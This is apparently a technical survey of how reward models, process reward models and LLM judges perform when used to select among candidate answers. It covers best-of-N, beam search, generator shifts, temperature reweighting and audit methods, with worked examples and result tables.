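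Their experiments compared beam search and best-of-N on four sets of mathematics problems with two generators. With 16 candidates, beam search won one of the eight comparisons, tied one and lost six. With 64, it won four, tied one and lost three. Snell and colleagues found the opposite trend. Both studies tested searches that kept a quarter of the prefixes in each round, so the share kept doesn't explain the difference. Their generators, evaluators and final selection rules all differed, and two of the four problem sets have only 30 problems each.

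In a broader comparison, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found no clear benefit from search. They tested one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with its companion process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% accuracy and the better of two beam searches averaged 71.9%. The difference was not significant, but the search used considerably more compute. Raising the number of options per step from 6 to 20 in greedy search didn't help. The evaluator was the limiting factor, since at least one of eight independent solutions was correct 79.8% of the time.

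Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether a solution would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some decline at earlier steps is unavoidable, because even a perfect evaluator can't predict with certainty how an unfinished solution will end. But the correlation was also lower on problem sets the evaluator hadn't been trained on, which suggests that unfamiliar problems made the scores less reliable.

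Search can help considerably when the scorer is good enough. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran the same beam search with two scorers on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was a process reward model. The other was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model finds its own text. Keeping four prefixes and drawing four continuations of each changed accuracy as follows:

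| Generator | Accuracy without search | Change with process reward model | Change with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | +3.4 points | about 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | +6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | +8.9 points | −3.9 points |

Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates per step, 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the gap in quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the scores. The limit is about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ and about 91 when it is three times σ. A modest improvement in the scorer would therefore allow a much larger search.

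The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct regardless of the total, so adding candidates makes the choice harder. In real sampling, the number of correct candidates usually grows with the total, and normally distributed noise alone does not necessarily cause a decline. The experiments also used at most 16 candidates per step, too few to show where search with the process reward model would stop helping.

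The effect of adding candidates also depended on the evaluator in the larger beam searches of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that beam search on open-ended tasks improved steadily in every setting as the number of continuations per step rose from 4 to 20. A language-model judge scored each partial answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric. But with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, beam search did worse than generating a single answer directly, especially at the smaller budgets.

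### When the scores are exact

A search can also fail when the evaluator makes no errors. Many process reward models estimate how well the generator will do on average from a given prefix, but the prefix with the best average may not lead to the best answer.

Suppose a solution can begin with step A or step B, each with probability one half. Every solution that begins with A has a quality of 0.6. Of those that begin with B, 10% have a quality of 1 and the rest 0.5, for an average of 0.55. A greedy search that scores each step by the exact average quality of its solutions keeps A whenever both steps are among the options, and then it can't return anything better than 0.6. Best-of-50 with a perfect evaluator finds a solution of quality 1 about 92% of the time.

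*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a more extreme case for solutions with H steps. By the halfway point, beam search with exact values has discarded every prefix that starts with a particular first step, for any beam width up to 2^(H/2 − 1), or about 524,000 when H is 40. The result is much worse than sampling each answer with probability proportional to its ordinary probability times its reward. Better training data for the evaluator wouldn't help in such a case, because the search is maximising the wrong quantity.

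### Long solutions

The number of steps also affects how reliable the scores are. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared process reward models with outcome reward models, which score the whole solution once, across 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Its tests selected among complete solutions, so they are relevant to guided search only as evidence about the quality of the step scores.

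One proof shows that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process reward model's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For example, if a solution's score is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, so the errors in those logarithms add up. If these errors are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.05 after five steps and 0.5 after fifty.

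For outcome reward models, Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that doesn't depend on the solution's length. This proof assumes a limit on the variance of the error for the whole solution, while the proof for process reward models assumes a minimum average variance per step, so part of the contrast comes from the assumptions. In the experiments, the process models that output only numbers used the lowest step score instead of the product of the step scores, so their errors need not add up across steps.

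The measurements support the theory mainly for process models that write out an assessment of each step. Across subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for these models and −0.06 for process models that output only numbers. It was 0.40 for outcome models that write out an assessment and 0.32 for outcome models that output only numbers. In mathematics, where human annotators had labelled the steps, process models that output only numbers did better than outcome models of the same kind.

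Search can go wrong when a solution contains a mistake but later recovers. Such recoveries occurred in 15.3% of the cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step. The process models did particularly badly on these solutions because they are trained to treat everything after the first wrong step as wrong. A guided search that relied on such a model would probably discard the solution at its first mistake, before the generator could correct it.

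The process models that write assessments also had too few long solutions in their training data. Lee and colleagues kept a written assessment only if its verdicts matched the labels for every step up to the first mistake, and assessments of long solutions often failed this check. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another, rose from 0.20 to 3.08 after filtering between the solution lengths in the training and test sets. Selection tended to help less in subjects with a larger mismatch. But correcting labels or relaxing the filter to keep more solutions didn't substantially reduce the mismatch or improve selection, so they couldn't confirm that the mismatch was the cause.

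Search can change the length of solutions. In experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, tree search returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-N did. When a solution's score is the minimum or the product of its step scores, adding a step can never raise it, so short solutions have the same kind of advantage as short translations. Snell and colleagues used only the score of the last step, so the one- and two-step solutions they observed must have had another cause.

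## What happens when a different model writes the candidates?

A guided search pushes a model towards answers it would rarely write unaided. Replacing the model has a broader effect because the new model has its own style, typical answer length and common mistakes, even if the developer keeps the same prompt, temperature and number of candidates.

### Why a new generator is a new sampler

Changing the temperature alters a model's token probabilities by a fixed rule, but no such rule relates the probabilities of two different models. One model may often start a proof with a step that the other almost never takes, and these differences compound over a long answer. The density ratios are then so large that the change-of-measure bound is usually useless, and only experiments can show how much accuracy an evaluator loses.

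A better generator can make the selected answers worse. In the three-answer example, suppose a newer model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05. Its answers have an average quality of 0.655, compared with 0.589 for the old model's. But the evaluator ranks c first even though it is worthless, and a pool of 16 now contains c 56% of the time. The expected quality of best-of-16 therefore falls from 0.786 to 0.352, and the best number of candidates falls from 14 to two. If the newer model never produced c, the same evaluator would rank all its answers correctly. The outcome depends on which mistakes the new model makes, which can't be determined from its average quality.

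Snell and colleagues found that a reward model trained on GPT-4's solutions gave high scores to wrong solutions from PaLM 2. They suspected a mismatch between the two models' outputs, but their experiment couldn't isolate the cause.

### Moving the errors away from the training data

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the errors more systematically. Its verifier is a language model that writes a test for a proposed software repair and accepts the repair if it passes. During training, the verifier was rewarded for writing tests that wrong repairs failed. Some of these repairs were the model's own failed attempts. Others came from a program that altered code by fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary or reversing a condition, and from a separate language model that wrote subtler variants.

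The researchers then measured how often the verifier rejected wrong repairs from four sources, on issues excluded from its training. They ran the same test on the base model, which had none of this training, and on an intermediate version fine-tuned on recorded repair sessions.

| Source of the wrong repairs | Rejected by base model | Rejected after fine-tuning | Rejected after full training | Correct repairs accepted after full training |
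|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based changes of the kinds used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| Rule-based changes of other kinds | 64% | 73% | 84% | 78% |
| Variants by a language model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| Real failed repairs by other systems | 51% | 62% | 74% | 78% |

The fully trained verifier became worse at telling correct repairs from wrong ones, rather than just more lenient, because it accepted more wrong repairs while its acceptance rate for correct ones stayed between 76% and 80%. If a third of the candidates were correct, an accepted repair would be correct 82% of the time when the wrong candidates came from the first source, and 60% of the time when they came from the last.

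Mohsin and colleagues attribute the decline entirely to unfamiliar errors, because the issues stayed the same. But the base model had no training on any of the four sources, and its rejection rate still fell by 21 points, compared with 17 for the fully trained verifier. Real failed repairs are evidently harder to detect, perhaps because they come from attempts at a correct fix.

Whether unfamiliarity explains any of the decline depends on how one measures the benefit of training. Full training raised the rejection rate by 19 points for the first source and 23 for the last, which suggests that the benefit did not shrink. But it eliminated 68% of the base model's wrong acceptances for the first source and only 47% for the last. This second result could mean that training helped most against errors like those in the training data, or that subtle errors remain hard to catch after any training.

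The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper also reports an overall rejection rate of 87.4% for wrong repairs by several models, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% in the table.

A further comparison gives better evidence that variety in the training errors matters. When training used only rule-based changes, the verifier's tests caught every error on all the training issues but only 66% of newly generated errors on other issues. Adding variants written by a strong language model made training harder, and the tests caught every error on only 88% of the training issues, but detection on other issues rose to 85%.

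### Harder candidates or unfamiliar ones?

Comparing two evaluators, each trained on a different generator's answers, can help show whether an evaluator does worse on a new generator's answers because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder to judge. Suppose evaluator A judges 90% of generator A's answers correctly but only 75% of generator B's. If evaluator B, which was trained on generator B's answers, judges only 80% of them correctly, most of evaluator A's 15-point drop probably reflects the difficulty of those answers rather than their unfamiliarity.

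The evaluators may also differ in quality. Adding the two matched results and subtracting the two mixed ones cancels out both this difference and the difference in difficulty between the generators' answers, provided that their effects add. If evaluator B is right about 85% of generator A's answers, the result is (90 + 80) − (75 + 85) = 10 points, or an average advantage of 5 points for each evaluator on familiar answers.

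Mohsin and colleagues tested all four pairings of repair writer and verifier, with either the base model or the fully trained model in each role, and measured the share of issues that each pairing resolved.

| Model that writes the repairs | With the base verifier | With the trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 31.9% | 36.5% |
| Trained | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The matched results add up to 74.9 and the mixed ones to 75.0, a difference of −0.1 points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 2.4. The trained verifier was about as useful with the old generator as with the new one. This result is reassuring for a developer who updates a model and keeps its verifier. It is a weak test of switching to an unrelated model, because both generators are versions of the same model and the base verifier had no special training on the base model's repairs.

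A change of generator or task can also make a verifier's approval less trustworthy, even if the verifier accepts the same share of wrong candidates. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, the trained verifier accepted 12.7% of incorrect repairs, compared with 12.6% on the original benchmark. But only 24.7% of the repairs it accepted were correct, down from 41.7%. A likely reason is that more of the repairs it judged were wrong, since the model writing them solved only 20.2% of these issues on its first attempt, compared with 43.0% on the original benchmark.

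### When the right score depends on the generator

Unlike the correctness of a finished answer, the right score for an unfinished one often depends on which model is generating it. Many process reward models predict how likely the generator is to reach a correct answer from a given prefix. A strong model may succeed from a prefix that a weaker one can't complete, so replacing the generator changes what the evaluator should predict.

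Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts. Let r be the evaluator's score for a prefix, q₁ the probability that the model behind the training labels completes it correctly, and q₂ the same probability for the new generator. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The difference r − q₁ is the evaluator's error for the original generator, which more data or better training could reduce. The difference q₁ − q₂ comes from the change of generator and remains even if the evaluator is perfect for the original one.

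An evaluator trained on one generator's outputs can rank prefixes in the wrong order for another generator. Suppose the original generator succeeds 90% of the time from prefix A, which sets up a short but delicate calculation, and 80% of the time from prefix B, which leads to a longer but simpler one. A weaker generator succeeds 30% of the time from A and 60% from B. An evaluator that predicted the original generator's success rates exactly would choose A, even though the weaker generator does better from B. If the weaker generator instead succeeded 60% of the time from A and 50% from B, the evaluator's scores would still be far too high, but it would choose the right prefix.

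Qiao and colleagues looked for both kinds of error on problems that combine text and images. They trained a process reward model on the success rates of the InternVL2.5 family of models. When the generator matched the one that produced the labels, the errors centred on zero for familiar types of problem and were much larger on a geometry set left out of training. When a small model with 2 billion parameters completed the solutions instead, the scores were too high on average, even on a familiar set of problems, and the bias was greater on an unfamiliar one. The familiar set gives clearer evidence that the generator matters, because the type of problem hadn't changed.

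The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, uses 20 small scoring networks attached to one language model. Each network predicts the probability of success from a given prefix, and another network weights these predictions. The weighting network is trained on data held out from the scorers' training, and gives more weight to scorers whose predictions better fit the number of successes in 16 recorded attempts.

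The method then makes the score more conservative by giving lower predictions more weight. It multiplies each scorer's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that scorer's prediction, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The final score is the weighted average of the predictions. Suppose three scorers with equal initial weights predict 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their plain average is 0.77, but the final score is 0.60. If they predict 0.82, 0.80 and 0.78, the final score is 0.795, close to the plain average of 0.80.

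The correction is therefore large only when the scorers disagree. Their disagreement reflects the limits of their training and contains no information about the new generator. If all 20 scorers correctly learned that the original generator succeeds 90% of the time from a prefix, the final score stays near 0.9 however weak the new generator is.

The experiments tested the method on candidates from two models by different developers, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The mean squared error is the error between prefix scores and measured success rates.

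| Method | InternVL3-8B: accuracy | InternVL3-8B: squared error | Qwen3-VL-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 51.79% | – | 49.39% | – |
| Majority vote of 16 | 54.32% | – | 52.19% | – |
| Best-of-16, standard process reward model | 54.96% | 0.209 | 52.24% | 0.249 |
| Best-of-16, BayesianPRM | 56.50% | 0.173 | 53.05% | 0.221 |

About nine tenths of the standard model's squared error came from scores that were too high. BayesianPRM reduced the error for both generators and raised accuracy by 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. With the Qwen model's candidates, the standard reward model was no better than majority voting. The unfamiliar generator may have hurt its performance, but those candidates may also have been harder to choose among. On InternVL3-8B's candidates, removing BayesianPRM's learned weights lowered average accuracy by about 0.6 points,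 and removing its cautious adjustment lowered it by about 0.8.

In a separate experiment, Qiao and colleagues corrected the scores more effectively by training the weighting network on success rates measured with InternVL3-8B, the model that wrote the test candidates. The squared error fell from 0.173 to 0.123, a larger improvement than BayesianPRM had originally brought. Best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.50% to 56.75%, probably because lowering inflated scores mostly leaves their order unchanged. QR-PRM, an existing method that fine-tunes the evaluator on such data to predict a range for the success probability, had a squared error of 0.167 and an accuracy of 56.01%.

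BayesianPRM only adjusts scores downward. If the new generator is stronger than the original, the correct scores are higher than before, but the method would lower the evaluator's scores further. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment works best when most errors are overestimates, and that the right size of adjustment varies between data sets and generators.

### Why models can be poor judges of their own answers

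In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that language models were worse at judging their own answers than those of other models, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity were the main problem. They tested 37 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks. None of the models had special training as a verifier for the study. Each received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about it, and labelled it correct or incorrect. The solutions came from the judge itself, from other models in its family, or from models in other families.

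The main measure was "verifier gain", the share of answers accepted by the judge that are correct minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. It is the gain in accuracy if the solver could keep trying, without limit, until the judge accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of solver and judge with up to ten attempts per problem, and it predicted the actual improvements well.

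For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the gain was largest for answers from other families, smaller for answers from the same family and close to zero for the judge's own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, as measured by comparing lists of numbers that represent each solution's meaning.

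Shared mistakes are a plausible explanation. A model that misapplies a theorem when solving a problem may misapply it again when checking the solution. Some models also check their work while writing it. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a rough measure of self-checking, but the difference is very large. If a model has already checked its answer, a second check by the same model may find little, because the remaining errors are ones it missed the first time.

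Difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by 32 points for a solver that is right half the time, but by only 8 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model can therefore gain little from checking itself even if it judges its own answers as well as anyone else's. The rate at which a judge accepts wrong answers doesn't depend on the solver's accuracy in this way, but a strong model's few mistakes tend to be on hard problems, where errors are also hard to spot. Similarity is also an imperfect measure, because two accurate models will often write similar solutions. Comparing equally able judges from different families on the same answers would be a better test than comparing these averages.

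Verification brought larger gains on mathematics, logic problems and Sudoku than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much faster than solving the puzzle, but checking a factual claim usually requires the same knowledge as making it. A judge from another model family may therefore help less if both models lack the relevant fact.

These results don't apply directly to an evaluator trained on labelled answers. The labels show which of a generator's answers are wrong, so the evaluator can learn to recognise mistakes that an untrained judge would share. Familiarity with a generator can therefore help a trained evaluator, even though it can harm an untrained one. This benefit isn't guaranteed. In experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, a Llama-based reward model selected better among a Qwen model's answers than a Qwen-based one did.

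### Evaluators that transfer well

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that still works on outputs from new generators. It checks translations of ordinary-language problems into formal logic, which the program Z3 then solves. A translation can run without errors and still change the problem, for instance by reversing a "greater than" sign. Z3 may reach the same verdict as it would for a faithful translation, so the verdict alone can't reveal the mistake.

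The researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to judge whether a translation is faithful. They produced the labels by using Z3 to check whether each translation and a reference version logically imply each other. The training set contained 2,591 translations by language models and 732 reference versions that the researchers had deliberately altered. The main test used 950 translations by language models, 260 of them wrong in this hidden way. The evaluator's AUC for telling correct translations from wrong ones was 0.961, and it was 0.955 after the researchers removed problems whose text had also appeared in training.

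Singh and colleagues say that the evaluator also works on translations by models that supplied none of its training data, and on formal styles absent from that data. The task probably makes this easier. Logical equivalence has an exact definition that doesn't depend on which model wrote the translation, and a formal language leaves less room for differences in style than prose does.

The evidence is weaker for new formal styles than for new translators, because the tests of new styles used deliberately altered references as the wrong translations. These may be easier to reject than real failures, as rule-based changes were in the experiment on software repairs. A high AUC also doesn't rule out a rare wrong translation that gets the top score in a large pool.

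The evaluator's design also mattered. An outcome reward model and a process reward model with the same base model, training data and amount of computation reached AUCs of only 0.762 and 0.756, respectively, on the same test. A different design largely avoided this failure, but a developer who saw only those two results might have blamed the candidates.

The prefix evaluator of Zhou and colleagues, trained on solutions from seven generators, also transferred well to a stronger model. The software-repair experiment with rule-based and model-written errors is more direct evidence that such variety helps, because the researchers changed the sources of error and measured the effect.

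## How can an evaluator be tested before the settings change?

Some evaluators lose accuracy when a new model writes the candidates, so developers have to test the one they plan to use. Many developers begin with a single measure of agreement, such as the correlation between scores and true quality, but an evaluator can do well on such a measure and still choose poor candidates.

### Why overall agreement can mislead

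Like AUC, a correlation computed over many prompts is higher when an evaluator can tell easy prompts from hard ones. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard one have 0.2 and 0.1. If an evaluator scores the four at 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with true quality, but it picks the worse answer to each question.

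*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the size of this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The dataset's reference labels stood in for true quality, although Landesberg notes that they are also a proxy. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 after each prompt's average was subtracted from both.

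The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. It closed 21.0% of the gap between random and perfect selection, a measure called "recovery". Recovery was low partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

Asking the judge which of two answers was better nearly eliminated ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures. The gain didn't carry over to choosing among four answers. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% when it compared all six pairs and 26.2% when it scored the answers one at a time. A result for two candidates is therefore weak evidence about four, let alone a hundred.

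The choice of test candidates can change the result more than the choice of judge. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad answer to every prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at ranking the original four. A pilot that drew four answers per prompt from a single model, as best-of-N usually does, found a recovery of only 2.2% despite a correlation of 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts and used a different judge, so the recovery figure could easily be far off.

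Recovery can be estimated without labeling every prompt. Labels for a random tenth of the 5,000 prompts gave an estimate of 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3% to 29.1%, which is precise enough to establish that a judge is weak.

### From single pairs to a pool

Pairwise accuracy within each prompt avoids comparing answers to easy prompts with answers to hard ones, but it still overstates how well an evaluator selects from a larger pool. To return the best answer, the evaluator has to rank it above all the others. If it ranks the best answer above each of seven others 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it ranks that answer above all seven only 48% of the time.

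In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test that shows this drop. They took records of research agents, which search for information in many steps and then write a report. A language model inserted one specific error at one place in each record and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the error was present in the altered version and absent from the original. A judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a mistake.

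Fourteen judges scored whole records or reports. The best results were 45.7% for reasoning errors, 54.5% for tool-use errors and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Scoring each step separately raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%.

The researchers then put each original in a group with four to seven flawed versions of itself and required the judge to score it above them all. Accuracy fell, most of all for the long records of reasoning and tool use. Some drop was certain, because a judge can't score the original above every flawed version more often than it scores it above any one of them. These groups are also unusually hard to judge because all the candidates are near-copies. But they are a fair test of the fine distinctions that matter near the top of a ranking, and if a judge fails with eight candidates, there is little reason to trust it with 800.

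### Estimating the whole curve from one labelled pool

A developer can measure best-of-N directly without collecting new labels for every N. Draw M answers to a prompt, label them all and rank them by the evaluator's score, with rank 1 the highest. Now imagine choosing N of the M answers at random and returning the one with the highest score. The answer ranked r wins if the group contains it and takes its other N − 1 members from the M − r answers below it. Its chance of selection is therefore

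C(M − r, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With M = 4 and N = 2, the four ranks have chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. Multiplying each chance by the answer's label and adding up gives the expected quality of best-of-N on this prompt. The estimate is unbiased for every N up to M, because a random group of N from M independent draws is itself N independent draws. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) already contains the formula.

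The labels must come from somewhere other than the evaluator. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* shows that replacing them with the evaluator's own ranks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives exactly N/(N + 1), which rises with N in the same way whether the evaluator is perfect or useless. A milder version of this mistake arises with judges whose scores vary from run to run. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the scores that picked the winner can overstate its expected score, and that holding back at least one independent score per candidate makes an unbiased estimate possible.

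A second learned evaluator can supply the labels. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a system that answers questions by browsing the web, used a reward model trained on separate data to rate the selected answers. This second model's ratings predicted human preferences well up to 64 candidates, but the researchers expected the ratings to become too high with many more candidates, because selection would start to favor answers that the second model also overrated.

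Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, applied the formula to decisions that follow written rules, such as whether a contract permits something. Six models each generated 16 answers to every prompt, and three reward models built on the same language model then chose among them. The first reward model received only the prompt and the final decision, while the second also received the written reasoning. Both were trained on labels for correctness. The third received the same input as the second but was trained on labels for whether the reasoning stated all the required grounds.

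The three evaluators were about equally good at telling correct from incorrect answers on a balanced test set, with AUCs of 0.896, 0.915 and 0.919. The table shows their percentage accuracy on pools that contained both correct and incorrect answers.

| N | Perfect selection | Decision only | Decision and reasoning | Trained on stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
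| 4 | 85.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| 8 | 93.9 | 70.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| 12 | 97.7 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 100 | 71.1 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

At N = 16, the best and worst evaluators are eight points apart. The gap over all pools was only 1.7 points, because that figure includes pools where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and no selector can change the result there. The decision-only model's accuracy stops improving after about 12 candidates. It then dips by 0.15 points, which is too small to show a real decline. The model's recovery began falling earlier, while accuracy was still rising, and dropped from 37% at N = 4 to 30% at N = 16.

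This experiment can't show what would happen with more than 16 candidates, because the formula requires choosing them from a pool of 16 without replacement. Drawing with replacement would give a result, but as the number of candidates grew, it would only return the pool's top answer more often. It couldn't add answers the pool missed, and an answer that comes up once in a hundred draws is missing from 85% of pools of 16. As the earlier example of two made-up evaluators showed, a difference too small to see at N = 16 can be very large in bigger pools, so a developer who plans to use 1,000 candidates needs pools of at least 1,000.

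Estimates are also less reliable as N approaches the pool size M. At N = 16, each pool of 16 contributes only one answer's label, so averaging out the noise takes many prompts. The same six models wrote the training and test answers in *RGDT-Bench*, so its curves don't measure the effect of changing the generator.

### What a random audit can miss

Labelling a thousand answers to every prompt is rarely practical. A smaller audit involves labelling a random sample of answers and counting the failures, meaning bad answers that the evaluator scores above the good ones. In the three-answer example, there is a 74% chance that the failure, c, won't appear in an audit of 300 draws. About 3,000 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing c at least once.

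Suppose the 300 draws show no failures. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the exact upper limit on the failure rate after n draws without a failure, which is 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence 1 − α. With n = 300 and α = 0.05, the limit is 0.99%. At that rate, a pool of 100 candidates would contain at least one failure 63% of the time.

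In general, if n labelled draws contain no failures, the chance that a pool of N candidates contains one could still be up to 1 − 0.05^(N/n). Lowering this limit to 5% takes about 58 clean labelled draws per candidate in the pool, or 5,840 for N = 100. If the audit covers many prompts, the limit applies to the average across prompts, and the average share of pools with a failure can be well below it. Failures concentrated on 1% of prompts would appear in only 1% of pools, however large the pools are, but in nearly every pool for those prompts.

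Labeling only the answers the evaluator selects is far more efficient than a random audit. If the evaluator selects one answer from each of 300 pools of 100, and none of the 300 selected answers is bad, then best-of-100 returns a bad answer at most about 1% of the time, with the same 95% confidence. A random audit would need nearly 30,000 labels to support that claim. Both methods generate about 30,000 answers, but the first uses the evaluator's scores to identify the answers that would be returned, and only those need labels.

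Labels for the winners alone can't show whether the evaluator rejected something better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a general version of this for filters that choose which documents people review. Labels for the documents a filter selects give no useful limit on how much relevant material it left out. Measuring recovery therefore requires labels for some of the rejected candidates.

Testers can also reduce the number of samples they need by drawing rare answers more often than the model would, then weighting the results to correct for this. For most prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples gave estimates of the rate of harmful output close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

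### Reusing old labels at a new temperature

The same weighting could, in principle, turn labels collected at one temperature into an estimate for another. Each old answer's weight would be its probability under the new sampler divided by its probability under the old one.

The usual check on such an estimate is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each answer's weight. It equals the number of answers when all the weights are equal and approaches one when a single answer has nearly all the weight. For example, Zhao and colleagues weighted 11,856 training answers by factors between about 0.2 and 14.7, which gave an effective sample size of 5,428.

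For long answers the weights quickly become too uneven. In the earlier example, an answer has twenty positions at which a rare token has probability 0.1 at temperature 1 and 0.25 at temperature 2. Going from temperature 1 to 2 divides the effective sample size by 1.25^20, or about 87, so 1,000 labelled answers are worth about 12. Going from temperature 2 to 1, they are worth about 104. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that developers who train models this way usually correct token by token to avoid this, but that approximation doesn't give an unbiased estimate for whole answers.

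Cooling also fails if the change is large enough. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes an attempt to represent a much sharper distribution with 16 candidates drawn at temperature 1. One candidate had practically all the weight from the first block of 64 tokens onwards. The program raised no error, and nothing unusual appeared in the training log.

Reweighting for a larger N is less erratic, because best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates the weight of one labelled answer per prompt by comparing its score with those of unlabelled draws. The number of labels needed for a given precision still grows with N. When scores don't tie, the effective sample size is about 2/N of the number of prompts, so at N = 256, labels for 4,000 prompts give an effective sample size of about 31.

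A high effective sample size is only weak evidence that a reweighted estimate is reliable, though a low one is a clear warning. Suppose a developer reweights 300 draws of the three answers from temperature 1 to temperature 2. If the draws include c once, its weight of 22 lowers the effective sample size to about 124. If they miss c, which happens 74% of the time, the effective sample size is about 287, even though the estimate leaves out the one answer that matters. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar failure in real systems, where reweighted estimates were badly wrong even after a stabilising step raised the effective sample size above 90%.

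Reweighting old labels cannot cover answers to which the old sampler gave zero probability, such as c under top-p at 0.99 and temperature 1. A developer can estimate how often the new sampler produces such answers, without any labels, by drawing answers from it and counting how many contain a token that the old truncation rule would have excluded. If 2% do, the old labels provide no evidence about that 2%. In the worst case all of those answers could be failures, so they are the first ones to label.

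### Settings to report and runs to make

Readers can use a reported accuracy only if they can tell how far their own set-up differs from the one tested. For both the training and the test candidates, a report should state the generator and its version, the prompt template, the temperature, the truncation rule and whether it is applied before or after temperature, the length limit and any search procedure. For selection, it should also state N, the pool size M, how ties are broken and who or what supplied the labels. Landesberg recommends publishing the within-prompt correlation, the tie rate, recovery and the share of prompts on which the evaluator finds the best answer. The report should also give accuracy under random and perfect selection, since a change of settings usually changes both, along with accuracy under the evaluator's selection.

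The test should start from the training sampler and change one setting at a time on the same prompts, then change the settings together. The three-answer example, with the new generator from the previous section, shows what the combined run adds. That generator produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.35, 0.6 and 0.05 at temperature 1.

| Run | N | Temperature | Generator | Quality with this evaluator | Quality with a perfect evaluator |
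|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 1 | old | 0.725 | 0.728 |
| More candidates | 16 | 1 | old | 0.786 | 0.799 |
| Higher temperature | 4 | 2 | old | 0.694 | 0.757 |
| New generator | 4 | 1 | new | 0.647 | 0.792 |
| All three | 16 | 2 | new | 0.071 | 0.800 |

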